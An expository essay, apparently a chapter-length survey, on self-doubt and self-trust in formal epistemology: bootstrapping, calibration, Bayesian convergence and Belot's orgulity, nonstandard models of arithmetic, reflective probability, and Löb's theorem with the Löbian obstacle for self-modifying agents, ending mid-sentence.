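An agent that tries to justify trusting itself by checking its own record can easily go wrong, as Jonathan Vogel (2000) and Stewart Cohen (2002) showed. In Vogel's example, a driver trusts her petrol gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and then counts the reading as correct. After a few weeks she has a perfect record of successes, and infers that the gauge is reliable. This reasoning, which philosophers call bootstrapping, is worthless because a broken gauge would have produced the same record.

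The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt describes a similar danger for a pilot. She calculates that she has enough fuel to fly fifty miles beyond her planned airport, then sees that she is at 10,500 feet, where lack of oxygen can impair her judgment without her noticing. If she stays confident in the calculation, she can use it to conclude that the altitude has not impaired her judgment. By doing this often enough, she could build an apparent record of sound judgment at high altitude without once checking the fuel. A coherent Bayesian who fully trusted her own judgment would neither gain nor lose confidence this way, because she was already certain of the result, and her trust would remain as unsupported as before. By Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster is in much the same position.

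The usual remedy is to require evidence of reliability that doesn't depend on the judgment in question. Christensen holds that the pilot must set aside, or "bracket", her calculation while she considers whether she was fit to make it. He proposes that one's credence should match the credence one thinks a maximally rational person would have in the same situation. This principle explains why the pilot should become less confident, but it doesn't help someone with a perverse idea of maximal rationality. Adam Elga also pointed out that even a maximally rational person might be unsure of being maximally rational.

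Roger White considered a rule that a person's credence in a conclusion they reach should equal their expected reliability, assessed independently of the reasoning that led to it. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz object that the rule ignores how good the reasoning was. Suppose Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Anton has reasoned well and Ana badly, and both learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under White's rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion. Sliwa and Horowitz think both should be 60% confident in the conclusion that the evidence supports. Roush points out that Ana can't follow this advice because she doesn't know which conclusion that is.

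Roush's own proposal uses a person's calibration curve, which gives the objective probability that a claim is true given the person's confidence in it. If an eyewitness is 90% confident, and claims she holds with that confidence have a 70% chance of being true, she should lower her confidence to 70%. The rule can also raise the confidence of someone who is usually too cautious. It follows from coherence together with the Principal Principle, which requires credences to match known chances. Self-doubt is coherent under this rule because the witness compares her credence with a chance, not with another of her credences.

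Roush's condition is the most useful of these because it requires outside evidence. One limitation is that nobody could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of their own curve. The agent also needs a prior to project the curve from past cases to the next one. Suppose a counter-inductivist has been right in 20 of his last 100 judgments and applies his rule to this record. His credence that he will be right next time is (80 + 1)/102, or about 0.79, so he treats independent evidence of his past failures as a reason to expect success.

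### The convergence theorem

Bayesians have often relied on the long run to make up for a poor start. The relevant theorem, which Joseph Doob published in 1953, requires countable additivity. This extends the third probability axiom to infinite lists, so that if no two of the claims A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on can be true together, the credence that at least one of them is true is the sum of the credences in each. Let H be any hypothesis whose truth depends only on an infinite sequence of coin tosses. (H must also be "measurable", a condition that covers any hypothesis one is likely to meet.) The theorem is that

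P(credence in H tends to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false) = 1.

The agent is certain that its credence in H will converge to the truth. The proof uses Reflection, since an agent that conditionalizes after every toss always expects its next credence to equal its present one, so its credences form a martingale. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges to a limit with probability 1. Here the limit is the truth value of H because the whole sequence of tosses determines whether H is true and, by countable additivity, a long enough finite part of the sequence nearly determines it, according to the agent's probabilities.

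The theorem doesn't apply to questions that the data leave open. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) gives the example of trying to learn from the tosses of a coin whether it is a nickel or a dime. A Bayesian agent can admit that it may never find out.

### Belot's charge of orgulity

In "Bayesian Orgulity" ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot argues that the theorem requires Bayesians to be arrogant. As with calibration, they must be certain of success even on problems where failure is typical. "Typical" again has Freedman's topological sense, which a game can illustrate. Two players build an infinite sequence of heads and tails by taking turns to add a finite run of any length. A property is typical if the second player can guarantee that the sequence has it, whatever the first player does.

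If a coin is fair, the frequency of heads tends to 1/2 with probability 1. But in the game, the second player can stop the frequency from converging at all. If the first player opens with 10 tosses, the second can add 90 heads, so that at least 90% of the tosses so far are heads. If the first player's reply brings the total to 1,000 tosses, the second can add 9,000 tails, which leaves at most 10% heads. The second player can keep alternating like this forever and, by making each run longer relative to the tosses before it, can even force the frequency arbitrarily close to 1 and to 0 infinitely often. Such sequences are therefore typical, although a fair coin has probability zero of producing one.

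Belot's main example concerns whether a sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats some finite pattern forever. Suppose an agent puts half its prior on a fair coin and spreads the other half over a list of all the periodic sequences. The first, which is all heads, gets nine-tenths of that half, the second gets nine-hundredths, and so on. An adversary begins by showing the agent ten heads. The fair coin had only a 1/1,024 chance of producing them, so the agent is now more than 99.8% sure that the sequence is periodic. The adversary then chooses each toss to contradict the periodic sequence with the most remaining weight. Each of these tosses divides the total weight of the periodic sequences by at least nine but only halves the weight of the fair coin, so the agent's credence that the sequence is periodic falls below 1/2 within five tosses. The adversary can then follow one of the surviving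 periodic sequences until the credence rises again, and can repeat this cycle endlessly.

This agent is open-minded in Belot's sense. After any data, some continuations would bring its credence that the sequence is periodic to at least 1/2, and others would bring it below 1/2. Belot proves that every open-minded agent keeps changing its mind forever on typical sequences, and so fails to converge to the truth. Methods of guessing that don't use probabilities do no better if they are open-minded in the same way. Belot objects that Bayesians, unlike people who use other methods, must give probability zero to the set of sequences on which their method fails, so they can't say that it is good but might fail.

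### Replies about typicality

Simon Huttegger replied that how large a set is topologically need not affect how confident someone should be. He also argued for representing unlimited data in other mathematical spaces, where the agent need not be certain of success. The first point is quite strong because, as with calibration, typicality matters mainly if an adversary chooses the sequence.

Jessica Cisewski and colleagues (2018) took Belot to be relying on a general standard, that nobody should give probability 1 to an atypical set of sequences. They rejected this standard because it would forbid anyone from being sure that a coin is fair. Someone with that opinion gives probability 1 to the sequences whose limiting frequency of heads is 1/2, and that set is atypical. A stricter version, under which every atypical set must get probability 0, would require everyone to be certain that the frequency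 of heads will forever swing between values near 0 and values near 1.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, agree that these standards are implausible but deny that Belot's argument depends on them. On their reading, he claims only that some doubt about reaching the truth is sometimes permissible and that Bayesianism forbids it. Their reading seems better, since Belot accuses Bayesians of "forbidding a reasonable epistemological modesty".

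Typicality is also an odd measure of how well an agent does. An agent who is certain that the coin is fair will say "not periodic" whatever it sees, so it is wrong about every periodic sequence. But periodic sequences are atypical, so this agent converges to the truth on typical sequences, while the open-minded agent doesn't.

Later work shows that the result depends on the question, and that Bayesian convergence to the truth is typical for some classes of question. For example, if the question is whether the coin will ever land heads, any agent that gives positive probability to every finite run becomes certain of the right answer at the first head, so it can fail only on the sequence with no heads. However, every sufficiently complex class includes questions for which convergence is atypical. For certain natural classes of computationally describable questions, particular typical collections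 of sequences guarantee convergence on every question in the class.

Belot's *Edenic Orgulity* (2023) restates the charge as a choice between bets, with typicality in a minor role. A gardener has two coins, one whose bias is a rational number and one whose bias is irrational. He picks one at random, with equal chances, and tosses it forever. A player sees each result, makes a guess after each toss, and wins a piece of fruit if the guesses converge to the truth. Otherwise something very unpleasant happens. In the first game, the player guesses the limiting frequency of heads. Guessing the frequency so far wins with probability 1, whatever the bias. In the second game, the player guesses whether the limiting frequency is rational, and no strategy wins with probability 1 whatever the bias. Belot would play the first game and decline the second, which seems reasonable. But a Bayesian who wants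 the fruit must play both, because every countably additive prior gives probability 1 to winning each of them.

Belot's diagnosis is that Bayesians, when they act, don't distinguish between probabilities based on known chances and probabilities they supplied themselves. In the second game, the gardener tells the player almost nothing about how he chose the two coins, so nearly all of the player's certainty comes from the prior.

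### Dropping countable additivity

Another reply is to accept that modesty should be permissible and give up countable additivity to allow it. De Finetti had an older reason for giving up countable additivity. He thought a person could reasonably regard a lottery with one ticket for every whole number as fair. Countable additivity rules this out, because the tickets' equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity rather than 1. With only finite additivity, each ticket can have probability zero while the probability that some ticket wins is 1.

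In *Bayesian Humility*, Elga (2016) used this freedom to construct an agent who is sure it will fail to converge to the truth about whether the limiting frequency of heads is 0.9. Cisewski and colleagues disputed the details and offered a modified version in which the agent's credence stays at 1/2 whatever it observes.

Nielsen and Stewart extended the idea by mixing an ordinary prior with an unusual probability function U that gives probability 1 to every typical set, for example with weight 0.9 on the prior and 0.1 on U. If the sequences on which the resulting agent fails form a typical set, the agent gives that set a probability of at least 0.1. Nielsen and Stewart also prove that any ordinary prior has a modest counterpart that gives the same probability to every finite run of tosses, so the two agents would make the same forecasts and differ only about the infinite sequence.

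The proof that U exists uses the axiom of choice, so it gives no method of calculating U's values. Belot thinks that at least some rational priors should be computable, and sees obstacles to this for priors that are only finitely additive.

Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) raise a more serious objection in *Deceptive Credences*. They call an agent's credences deceptive on a sequence if those credences converge to certainty in a falsehood. Take the agent who mixes U and the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to 9, and let H be the hypothesis that the frequency of heads swings between 0 and 1 forever. The ordinary prior gives H probability zero. U gives it probability 1, because such sequences are typical, so the agent's initial credence in H is 0.1. But at every stage U gives all its weight to a single run of tosses, and these runs together make up one infinite sequence. As soon as the data depart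 from that sequence, U's share of the mixture drops to zero, and so does the agent's credence in H. If H is true, the agent will almost always become certain that it is false.

The agent gives a 10% probability to being deceived, but Gong and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect anything it does later. False certainty feels the same as true certainty and leads to the same decisions, so they don't regard such an agent as modest. The example also shows that an agent can satisfy Reflection but violate its long-run counterpart. There are only finitely many runs of a given length, so the agent satisfies Reflection for every fixed date, and its expected credence in H after a million tosses is still 0.1. But if its ordinary prior gives probability zero to each single sequence, it is also certain that its credence in H will eventually fall to zero and stay there.

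## Nonstandard beliefs about numbers and computations

An agent's credences about every finite run of tosses need not determine its credences about the infinite sequence. Similarly, in arithmetic, an agent can be right about each individual number but wrong about the numbers as a whole.

### A machine that never halts

Suppose a machine checks every proof in PA one by one and halts if it finds a proof of a contradiction. If PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the machine runs forever. Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA, which gives the consistent but unsound theory from the first section, amounts to believing that the machine halts.

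The theory is consistent because PA can't refute the added axiom without proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if PA is consistent. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of Schwarz's lecture notes, gives the proof:

1. Gödel constructed a sentence that is equivalent, provably in PA, to "PA does not prove this sentence". If PA proved the sentence, it would also prove that a proof exists, since a machine can check the proof. That would contradict the sentence, so a consistent PA doesn't prove it.
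2. The argument in step 1 is elementary enough to carry out within PA. So PA proves "if PA is consistent, it does not prove Gödel's sentence".
3. If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove that Gödel's sentence is unprovable. This is equivalent to the sentence itself, so PA would prove the sentence, which by step 1 happens only if PA is inconsistent.

Someone who accepts the enlarged theory is still right about whether the machine halts within n steps, for every ordinary number n. Running the machine for n steps is a finite calculation that PA can reproduce line by line, so PA proves that the machine does not halt within ten steps, within a billion steps, and so on for each n. The believer accepts all of these statements and also accepts that the machine halts.

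Logicians call a theory ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property, but also proves of each number 0, 1, 2 and so on that it lacks the property. (The Greek letter omega stands for the sequence of ordinary numbers.) Such a theory can still be consistent, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of these denials, which don't rule out a larger number with the property.

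Nonstandard models contain numbers larger than every ordinary number. To show that such a model exists, we add to PA a new name, c, and the axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2" and so on. Any finite selection of these axioms is true of the ordinary numbers if c names a big enough one. By the compactness theorem, a set of axioms has a model if every finite part of it does, so the whole list has a model, in which c is greater than every ordinary number. In a model of PA plus its own inconsistency, the machine halts at a step whose number is also greater than every ordinary number. The "proof" it finds there has a nonstandard code number, so nobody could write it down.

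PA's induction axioms do not exclude nonstandard numbers. The axioms cover only properties that PA's language can express, and in a nonstandard model no formula is true of exactly the ordinary numbers. Induction therefore can't be applied to the property of being ordinary, even though 0 is ordinary and n + 1 is ordinary whenever n is.

The believer will never lose a bet that has a deadline. The belief does harm only in open-ended decisions. For example, a believer who doesn't mind waiting would turn down $10 now for $1,000 when the machine halts, and would then wait forever.

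### Coherent credences as mixtures of theories

An agent with credences can hold the same belief. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein et al., 2016) defines coherence relative to a theory such as PA. The theory's theorems must have credence 1, as tautologies do, and the addition rule applies to any two sentences that the theory proves are not both true.

An agent can meet both conditions while giving credence 1 to "it halts" and credence 0 to "it halts within n steps" for every n. Like any consistent theory, PA plus the statement that PA is inconsistent can be extended to a consistent, complete theory, which contains either A or its negation for every sentence A. The agent gives credence 1 to every sentence in this complete theory and 0 to every other sentence.

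Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that all coherent credences are weighted mixtures of complete consistent theories. The weights come from a random procedure that goes through a list of all the sentences and accepts either the sentence or its negation at each step. It accepts the first sentence with probability equal to the agent's credence in it, and each later sentence with probability equal to the agent's credence in it given the choices already made. With probability 1 the result is a complete consistent theory, and the probability that it contains a given sentence equals the agent's credence in that sentence.

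For example, an agent might put weight 0.7 on the theory that contains all the truths of arithmetic and 0.3 on one that contains "it halts".

| Sentence | True arithmetic (weight 0.7) | Other theory (weight 0.3) | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine halts within ten steps | false | false | 0 |
| The machine halts within a billion steps | false | false | 0 |
| The machine halts | false | true | 0.3 |

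Watching the machine doesn't help this agent. Both theories imply that the machine will still be running after a billion steps, so seeing it run that long leaves the odds at seven to three.

Requiring countable additivity, which some philosophers gave up to make room for modesty, doesn't rule out these credences either. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that every coherent set of credences over PA corresponds to a countably additive set of weights on PA's models. The credences in "it halts at step 1", "it halts at step 2" and so on add up to 0, while the credence in "it halts" is 0.3. This doesn't violate countable additivity because in some models of PA the machine halts without halting at any ordinary step, so "it halts" does not mean the same as the infinite list of alternatives.

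Even natural priors have this defect. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one, adapted from work by Abram Demski, that builds a theory at random. It draws random programs, favoring shorter ones, and treats their output as claims about which sentences are true. It keeps each program's claims if they are consistent with PA and with everything kept so far. A short program that outputs "the machine halts" has a fixed chance of being drawn first, and its claim would then be kept because it is consistent with PA. The prior therefore assigns a fixed positive probability to the machine halting, as does any prior that assigns positive probability to every sentence PA cannot refute.

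### Knowing one's own credences

A coherent agent can hold the belief about the machine but doesn't have to. However, an agent that knows its own credences almost exactly cannot avoid nonstandard numbers.

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. In November 2012, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a way around this result at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI research group. In MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, released in 2013, they propose that a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate may still contain a symbol for an agent's own credences.

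The symbol can't be perfectly accurate. Suppose that whenever the agent's credence in a sentence is x, the agent is certain that it is x. Let G be the sentence "my credence in G is below 1". (Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences guarantees that there is such a sentence.)

- If the agent's credence in G is 1, the agent is certain that it is 1, and so certain that G is false. Its credence in G is then 0.
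- If the agent's credence in G is below 1, the agent is certain that it is below 1, which is what G asserts. Its credence in G is then 1.

Christiano and his co-authors avoid the contradiction by using open intervals, which leave out their endpoints. For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b, they require that

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

This reflection principle concerns an agent's present credences, not its later ones. It requires the agent's credence in G to be 1. If that credence were lower, it would lie in an open interval ending at 1, so the agent would be certain that it was below 1 and therefore certain of G, which is a contradiction. A credence of exactly 1 lies only in open intervals that extend beyond 1 on both sides, so the agent is certain that its credence in G is above 0.99, above 0.999, and so on. Because it is certain of G, it is also certain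 that this credence is below 1. It therefore believes that its credence falls short of 1 by less than any ordinary fraction, when the credence is in fact exactly 1.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, gives a similar example, the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The agent's credence in it is exactly 30%. The agent therefore thinks there is a 30% chance that its credence is slightly below 30%, though it is certain the figure is above 29.99%. In the discussion of the post, one of the draft's authors compares this limitation to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons between rounded decimals. This reply works for most practical purposes, since the agent can know its credences to as many decimal places as it likes.

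### Why such credences exist

To prove that some credences satisfy the scheme, we treat each coherent assignment of credences as a point in a space with one dimension for every sentence. The language includes the symbol for the agent's credences, but at first nothing connects the symbol to their actual values.

1. For each assignment P, list all the true statements of the form "a < P(A) < b". Let f(P) be the set of coherent assignments that are certain of everything on this list. The set is not empty, because everything on the list is true if the symbol stands for P.
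2. Any average of two members of f(P) is also a member. Now suppose that the assignments P₁, P₂, … converge to P, and that Q₁, Q₂, …, with each Qₙ a member of f(Pₙ), converge to Q. Then Q belongs to f(P). If P(A) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(A) from some point on, so all the later Qₙ are certain of the statement, and Q is too.
3. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a map with these properties on a compact, convex space has a point P that belongs to f(P). This P is certain of all the listed truths about itself.

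Step 2 would fail for exact values. If Pₙ(A) is 1 − 1/n, these credences converge to 1, but no Qₙ has to be certain that the credence in A is 1. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the proof shows only that such credences exist, not how to compute them.

### The price of self-knowledge

Benya Fallenstein proved that the infinitesimal error forces the agent to believe in nonstandard numbers. In the argument that *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* presents, the agent is certain, for each ordinary n, that its credence in G is above 1 − 1/n. By countable additivity, it puts all its weight on theories that contain all these statements. It is also certain that its credence in G is below 1. No ordinary number is below 1 and above 1 − 1/n for every ordinary n, so the agent gives no weight to theories in which the numbers and its credences are both ordinary.

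This belief has the same form as the one about the machine. A credence below 1 must fall short of 1 by at least 1/n for some n, but the agent denies this for every ordinary n. However, the error can be limited to the agent's beliefs about itself. The same construction works even if the agent starts out certain of every truth of arithmetic, including that the machine never halts, because some nonstandard models satisfy all those truths.

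Fallenstein's theorem depends on countable additivity. The same post constructs weights on ordinary theories alone that are only finitely additive and still satisfy a version of the scheme. This seems to help little, because the weights give every sentence the same credence as before. The agent would still be certain of G and of each statement that puts its credence in G closer to 1.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that an agent whose credences satisfy the scheme must give credence 0 to the claim that those credences are coherent and obey a similar scheme. This defeats the hope that an agent could gain more self-knowledge by conditionalizing on such claims, because conditionalization can't raise a credence of 0.

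Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, give axioms for credences in sentences about those same credences. Besides the usual laws of probability, they adopt a rule that whatever the axioms prove has credence 1. Their basic system is finitely additive and can be interpreted in the ordinary numbers, but it allows little self-knowledge. For example, adding the axiom "if my credence in A is 1, I am certain that it is 1" produces a contradiction.

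So does adding a version of Reflection for a single moment, which requires

P(A | P(A) = x) = x

whenever the agent gives positive credence to "P(A) = x". Van Fraassen considered this part of his principle uncontroversial. Take G again. Given that the agent's credence in G is 1, G is false, yet the principle would require credence 1 in G. The agent must therefore give credence 0 to "my credence in G is 1". This sentence is equivalent to the negation of G, so the agent's credence in G is 1. The axioms have now proved that this credence is 1, so by the rule the agent is certain of it, which contradicts the credence of 0. Cieśliński and colleagues add that the problem extends to ordinary Reflection, because an agent that learns nothing overnight may have the same credences tomorrow as today. The proof that conditionalizers satisfy Reflection is safe for coins and weather, but it doesn't carry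 over to sentences like G.

Another option is to give some sentences no exact credence. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore develops a semantics that may restrict the probability of certain self-referring sentences only to the range from 0 to 1, inclusive. Christiano and his co-authors found the corresponding treatment of truth unsatisfying, partly because it puts no limit on how many sentences remain undefined.

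### Gaifman's condition

Gaifman also introduced a condition that excludes the false belief about the machine. For any property F, it requires that

P(some number has F) = lim P(0 has F, or 1 has F, or … or n has F),

where the limit is taken as n grows. Equivalently, the credence that all numbers have F must equal the limit of the credences that the numbers up to n all have it. The agent's credence in "it halts within n steps" is 0 for every n, so its credence in "it halts" must also be 0.

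The condition has a much stronger effect on an agent that accepts PA. Mercier and colleagues prove that such an agent must give credence 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. It must therefore be right about Goldbach's conjecture, even if it has never checked an even number. The proof goes from simpler sentences to more complex ones. Suppose a finite calculation can settle whether any given number has property F. If some number has F, PA proves it, so the agent's credence that some number has F is 1. If no number has F, PA proves this for each number separately, so by the condition that credence is 0. The agent is therefore right about all such sentences of the form "some number has F", and by coherence about their negations, which have the form "all numbers have F". Repeating the argument extends the result to properties that themselves involve "some" or "all", however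 many times.

No program could compute such credences, even if it could consult a perfect oracle about which other programs halt. Any credences computed this way could be defined by a formula of arithmetic. Then "has credence 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski showed to be impossible.

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, accepted this consequence. They interpreted arithmetic in the ordinary numbers and were mainly interested in credences about observable properties, with arithmetic as a background tool. Mercier and colleagues show that this interpretation guarantees Gaifman's condition, because every possible situation then contains only the ordinary numbers. Gaifman and Snir proposed calling a prior definable if its credences in simple observational sentences are definable, because these determine all its other credences.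 But an agent that could work out only the observational credences would have no usable opinion about any sentence that contains nontrivial arithmetic.

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) extends the condition to higher-order logic, where it also restricts which interpretations can have weight. Priors like these can serve as an idealized model of what a reasoner with perfect mathematical knowledge would learn from observation, but they can't represent uncertainty about arithmetic.

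The condition can cause the problem it is meant to prevent. When Cieśliński and colleagues add it as an axiom to a similar system for credences about credences, the system remains consistent but becomes ω-inconsistent. The proof adapts McGee's argument about truth. Consider the list "I am certain of M", "I am certain that I am certain of M", and so on, where M is the sentence "something on this list is false". If M were false, everything on the list would be true. The agent would then be certain of M and of each item on the list. By the new axiom, it would also be certain that everything on the list is true, and so certain that M is false, contradicting its certainty of M. The axioms therefore prove M. But once they prove M, the rule lets them prove each item on the list, so they prove both that some item is false and every individual item. The system's purely mathematical theorems are all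 true, but Cieśliński and colleagues regard its ω-inconsistency as "almost as bad as full inconsistency".

### Sawin and Demski's theorem

A less demanding remedy might be to impose the condition only on simple generalizations, those for which a finite calculation settles each case. "The machine never halts" is one of them, so the agent would be certain that PA is consistent. It would also be certain of the consistency of every other consistent theory whose proofs a machine can check. A computable agent cannot meet this requirement, but perhaps a limit-computable one can. Credences are limit-computable if a program can produce, for each sentence, a sequence of estimates that converges to the credence.

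Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that, according to their abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a prior that converges to certainty in true simple generalizations and meets some plausible coherence conditions must give arbitrarily low credence to some short true sentences. These sentences are one level more complex than the simple generalizations and have the form "for every m there is an n such that …", like "above every number there is a pair of twin primes".

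A self-referential sentence shows how this happens for limit-computable credences. Let S be the sentence "the program's estimate for S falls below one in a million infinitely often".

1. Suppose S is false. Then there is some step k after which the estimate never falls below one in a million. "The estimate never falls below one in a million after step k" is a true simple generalization, so the agent is certain of it.
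2. This generalization implies that S is false, so by coherence the agent's credence in S is 0. But then the estimates converge to 0 and do fall below one in a million after step k. So S can't be false.
3. Since S is true, the estimates fall below one in a million infinitely often. They therefore converge to a credence of at most one in a million in a true sentence.

These mistakes can't be limited to a few odd sentences, where an agent might tolerate them. The agent gives credence 0 to every false sentence of this form, for the reason in step 2. If it gave more than 1% to all but finitely many of the true ones, a program with a finite table of exceptions could eventually sort the true sentences from the false, and computability theory rules this out.

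Herreshoff suggested giving up some coherence instead. An agent could build its random theories only from simple generalizations, so that some theories would leave more complicated questions open. Its credences in a complicated sentence and its negation could then add up to less than 1. The Dutch book argument has less force here than it had against Ann, because it depends on every bet eventually being settled, and a bet on such a sentence might never be settled.

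### The limits of definable priors

Mercier and colleagues ask what remains possible if an agent keeps coherence but gives up Gaifman's condition entirely. They consider two requirements that Putnam set for a formal theory of induction: its language must be able to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities must be accessible.

The construction starts with a limit-computable prior. A procedure goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it, which produces a complete theory. An agent that is certain of a single complete theory can't learn anything, so the prior mixes several such theories, each starting from different assumptions about observable facts.

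They then prove that no coherent prior over PA is computable. If one were, a program could go through the sentences in order and choose each sentence or its negation so that all its choices together always have positive credence. These choices would form a complete consistent extension of PA, but Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce one. The same argument excludes priors that a program can only approximate steadily from below or from above.

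An agent can make little use of a prior that is computable only in the limit, because it never knows how close an estimate is to the final value. Mercier and colleagues contrast this with statistical methods that also depend on long-run convergence but give some information about how fast they converge. They conclude that for finite beings such a prior is as useless as one that cannot be defined in arithmetic.

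Their construction can also bring back the false belief about the machine. PA doesn't refute "the machine halts", so if this sentence comes early enough in the list, the procedure accepts it, and every theory in the mixture may contain it. A different ordering would avoid this mistake, but no ordering avoids all such mistakes. Their theorem about Gaifman's condition shows that any coherent agent whose credences are definable in arithmetic must violate the condition somewhere. For some property, the agent's credence that some number has the property is higher than the limit, as n grows, of its credence that one of the first n numbers has it.

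## Trust in one's own proofs

A machine can check a proof line by line, which can help an agent that acts only on what it can prove avoid unsupported beliefs. It is harder for the agent to decide whether to rely on proofs it hasn't yet seen, such as those that it or its successors will find later.

### A proof of Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if a sufficiently strong theory T proves "if A is provable in T, then A", then T proves A. Graham Priest proves this in an essay for Inference (2021) using only three facts about provability. Pr(A) denotes the sentence "T proves A".

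- **Checking:** if T proves A, then T proves Pr(A), because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
- **Joining:** T proves "if Pr(if A, then B) and Pr(A), then Pr(B)", because a proof of the conditional and a proof of A together give a proof of B.
- **Internal checking:** T proves "if Pr(A), then Pr(Pr(A))", which is the checking fact stated within T.

Suppose that T proves "if Pr(A), then A".

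1. By Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if Pr(L), then A".
2. T therefore proves "if L, then, if Pr(L), then A". By checking, T proves that this sentence is provable, and joining (used twice) gives "if Pr(L), then, if Pr(Pr(L)), then Pr(A)".
3. By internal checking, Pr(L) implies Pr(Pr(L)). T therefore proves "if Pr(L), then Pr(A)".
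4. By the supposition, Pr(A) implies A, so T proves "if Pr(L), then A".
5. This sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By checking, T proves Pr(L). Together with step 4, this gives a proof of A.

This is why a consistent theory T can't prove its own soundness schema. An agent that reasons in T can prove "if T proves that the bridge is safe, then the bridge is safe" only if T proves that the bridge is safe.

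Priest compares the theorem with Curry's paradox, which concerns truth instead of provability. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Julius Caesar was a frog". Reasoning much like that in steps 3 to 6 then shows that Caesar was a frog, because "if A is true, then A" seems to hold for every A. Logicians usually respond by restricting that principle. Priest is dissatisfied with the corresponding restriction on provability, since every instance of a sound theory's soundness schema is true and a theory of arithmetic ought to capture the truths of arithmetic. He describes theories that prove all of those truths and their own soundness schema. They also prove some contradictions, but they use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Their logic also lacks modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and "if A, then B" to B. An agent that used such a theory also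 couldn't take a proof of a claim to rule out a proof of its denial.

### Smullyan's reasoner

Raymond Smullyan's puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987) presents the theorem as a story. A man with rheumatism trusts his doctor, who tells him that the baths on a certain island will cure him if he believes they will. Everyone on the island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. An islander tells the man, "If you ever believe I'm a knight, you'll believe that the baths will cure you."

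The man reasons: "Suppose I come to believe he's a knight. Then I'll believe what he told me, and I'll also know that I believe he's a knight, so I'll conclude that I believe the cure will work. Given the doctor's promise, I'll then believe the cure will work. So if I ever believe he's a knight, I'll believe the cure will work. That is what he told me, so he is a knight." The man now believes the islander is a knight, so he believes the cure will work. The doctor's promise has the form "if I believe A, then A", and the islander's remark plays the same role as the sentence L.

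Smullyan called reasoners modest if they trust only the particular beliefs they have good reasons for, as *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) recounts. Any consistent reasoner to which Löb's theorem applies must be modest.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that this modesty causes a problem, which they called the Löbian obstacle, for an agent that can rewrite its own program. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe it with a simple design. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A separate, untrusted program suggests other actions, each with a proof in a theory T that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent follows a suggestion only if the proof is valid. If T's theorems are true, the agent never does worse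 than its default in expectation, however bad the suggestions are.

Now suppose the suggestion is to switch to a faster program with the same design and the same theory. The natural argument for switching has three steps:

1. The new program will either take its default action or find a proof in T that another action is at least as good.
2. If T proves that an action is at least as good, then it is.
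3. The new program will therefore do at least as well as its default.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the new program's code, but step 2 is part of T's soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 2 for all the new program's possible actions only if it already proves that none of them is worse than the default. The agent therefore can't use this argument, even though its designers relied on it when they decided to build the agent.

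The agent could avoid the problem by predicting and checking all of its successor's actions in advance, but then it would have little need for a successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, that an account of trust must allow for successors whose actions the agent can't predict.

Fallenstein and Soares show that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves that doing so is better than not doing so. The machine has a further difficulty because its default is to keep running as a Gödel machine. It can't prove that its theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that it could later prove anything and might by luck adopt the best possible policy. It therefore can't prove that any action is strictly better than its default.

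### Successors with weaker theories

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. An agent with T₇ can prove that T₆'s theorems are true, so it can use the three-step argument to approve a successor with T₆. That successor can approve one with T₅, and so on, but after seven rewrites the agent has only ZFC and can't justify another rewrite this way. An agent that wants to improve itself would instead be weakening its theory at each step, because T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent and T₆, by Gödel's theorem, does not.

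Starting from a higher level only delays the end. Two agents also can't solve the problem by vouching for each other. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) note in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that a circle of theories, each proving the next consistent, would let the first theory prove its own consistency.

An endless descent is possible if agents trust their successors in a more limited way. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines a theory Tₙ for each number n. (These are different from the theories above.) Tₙ consists of PA and the axiom

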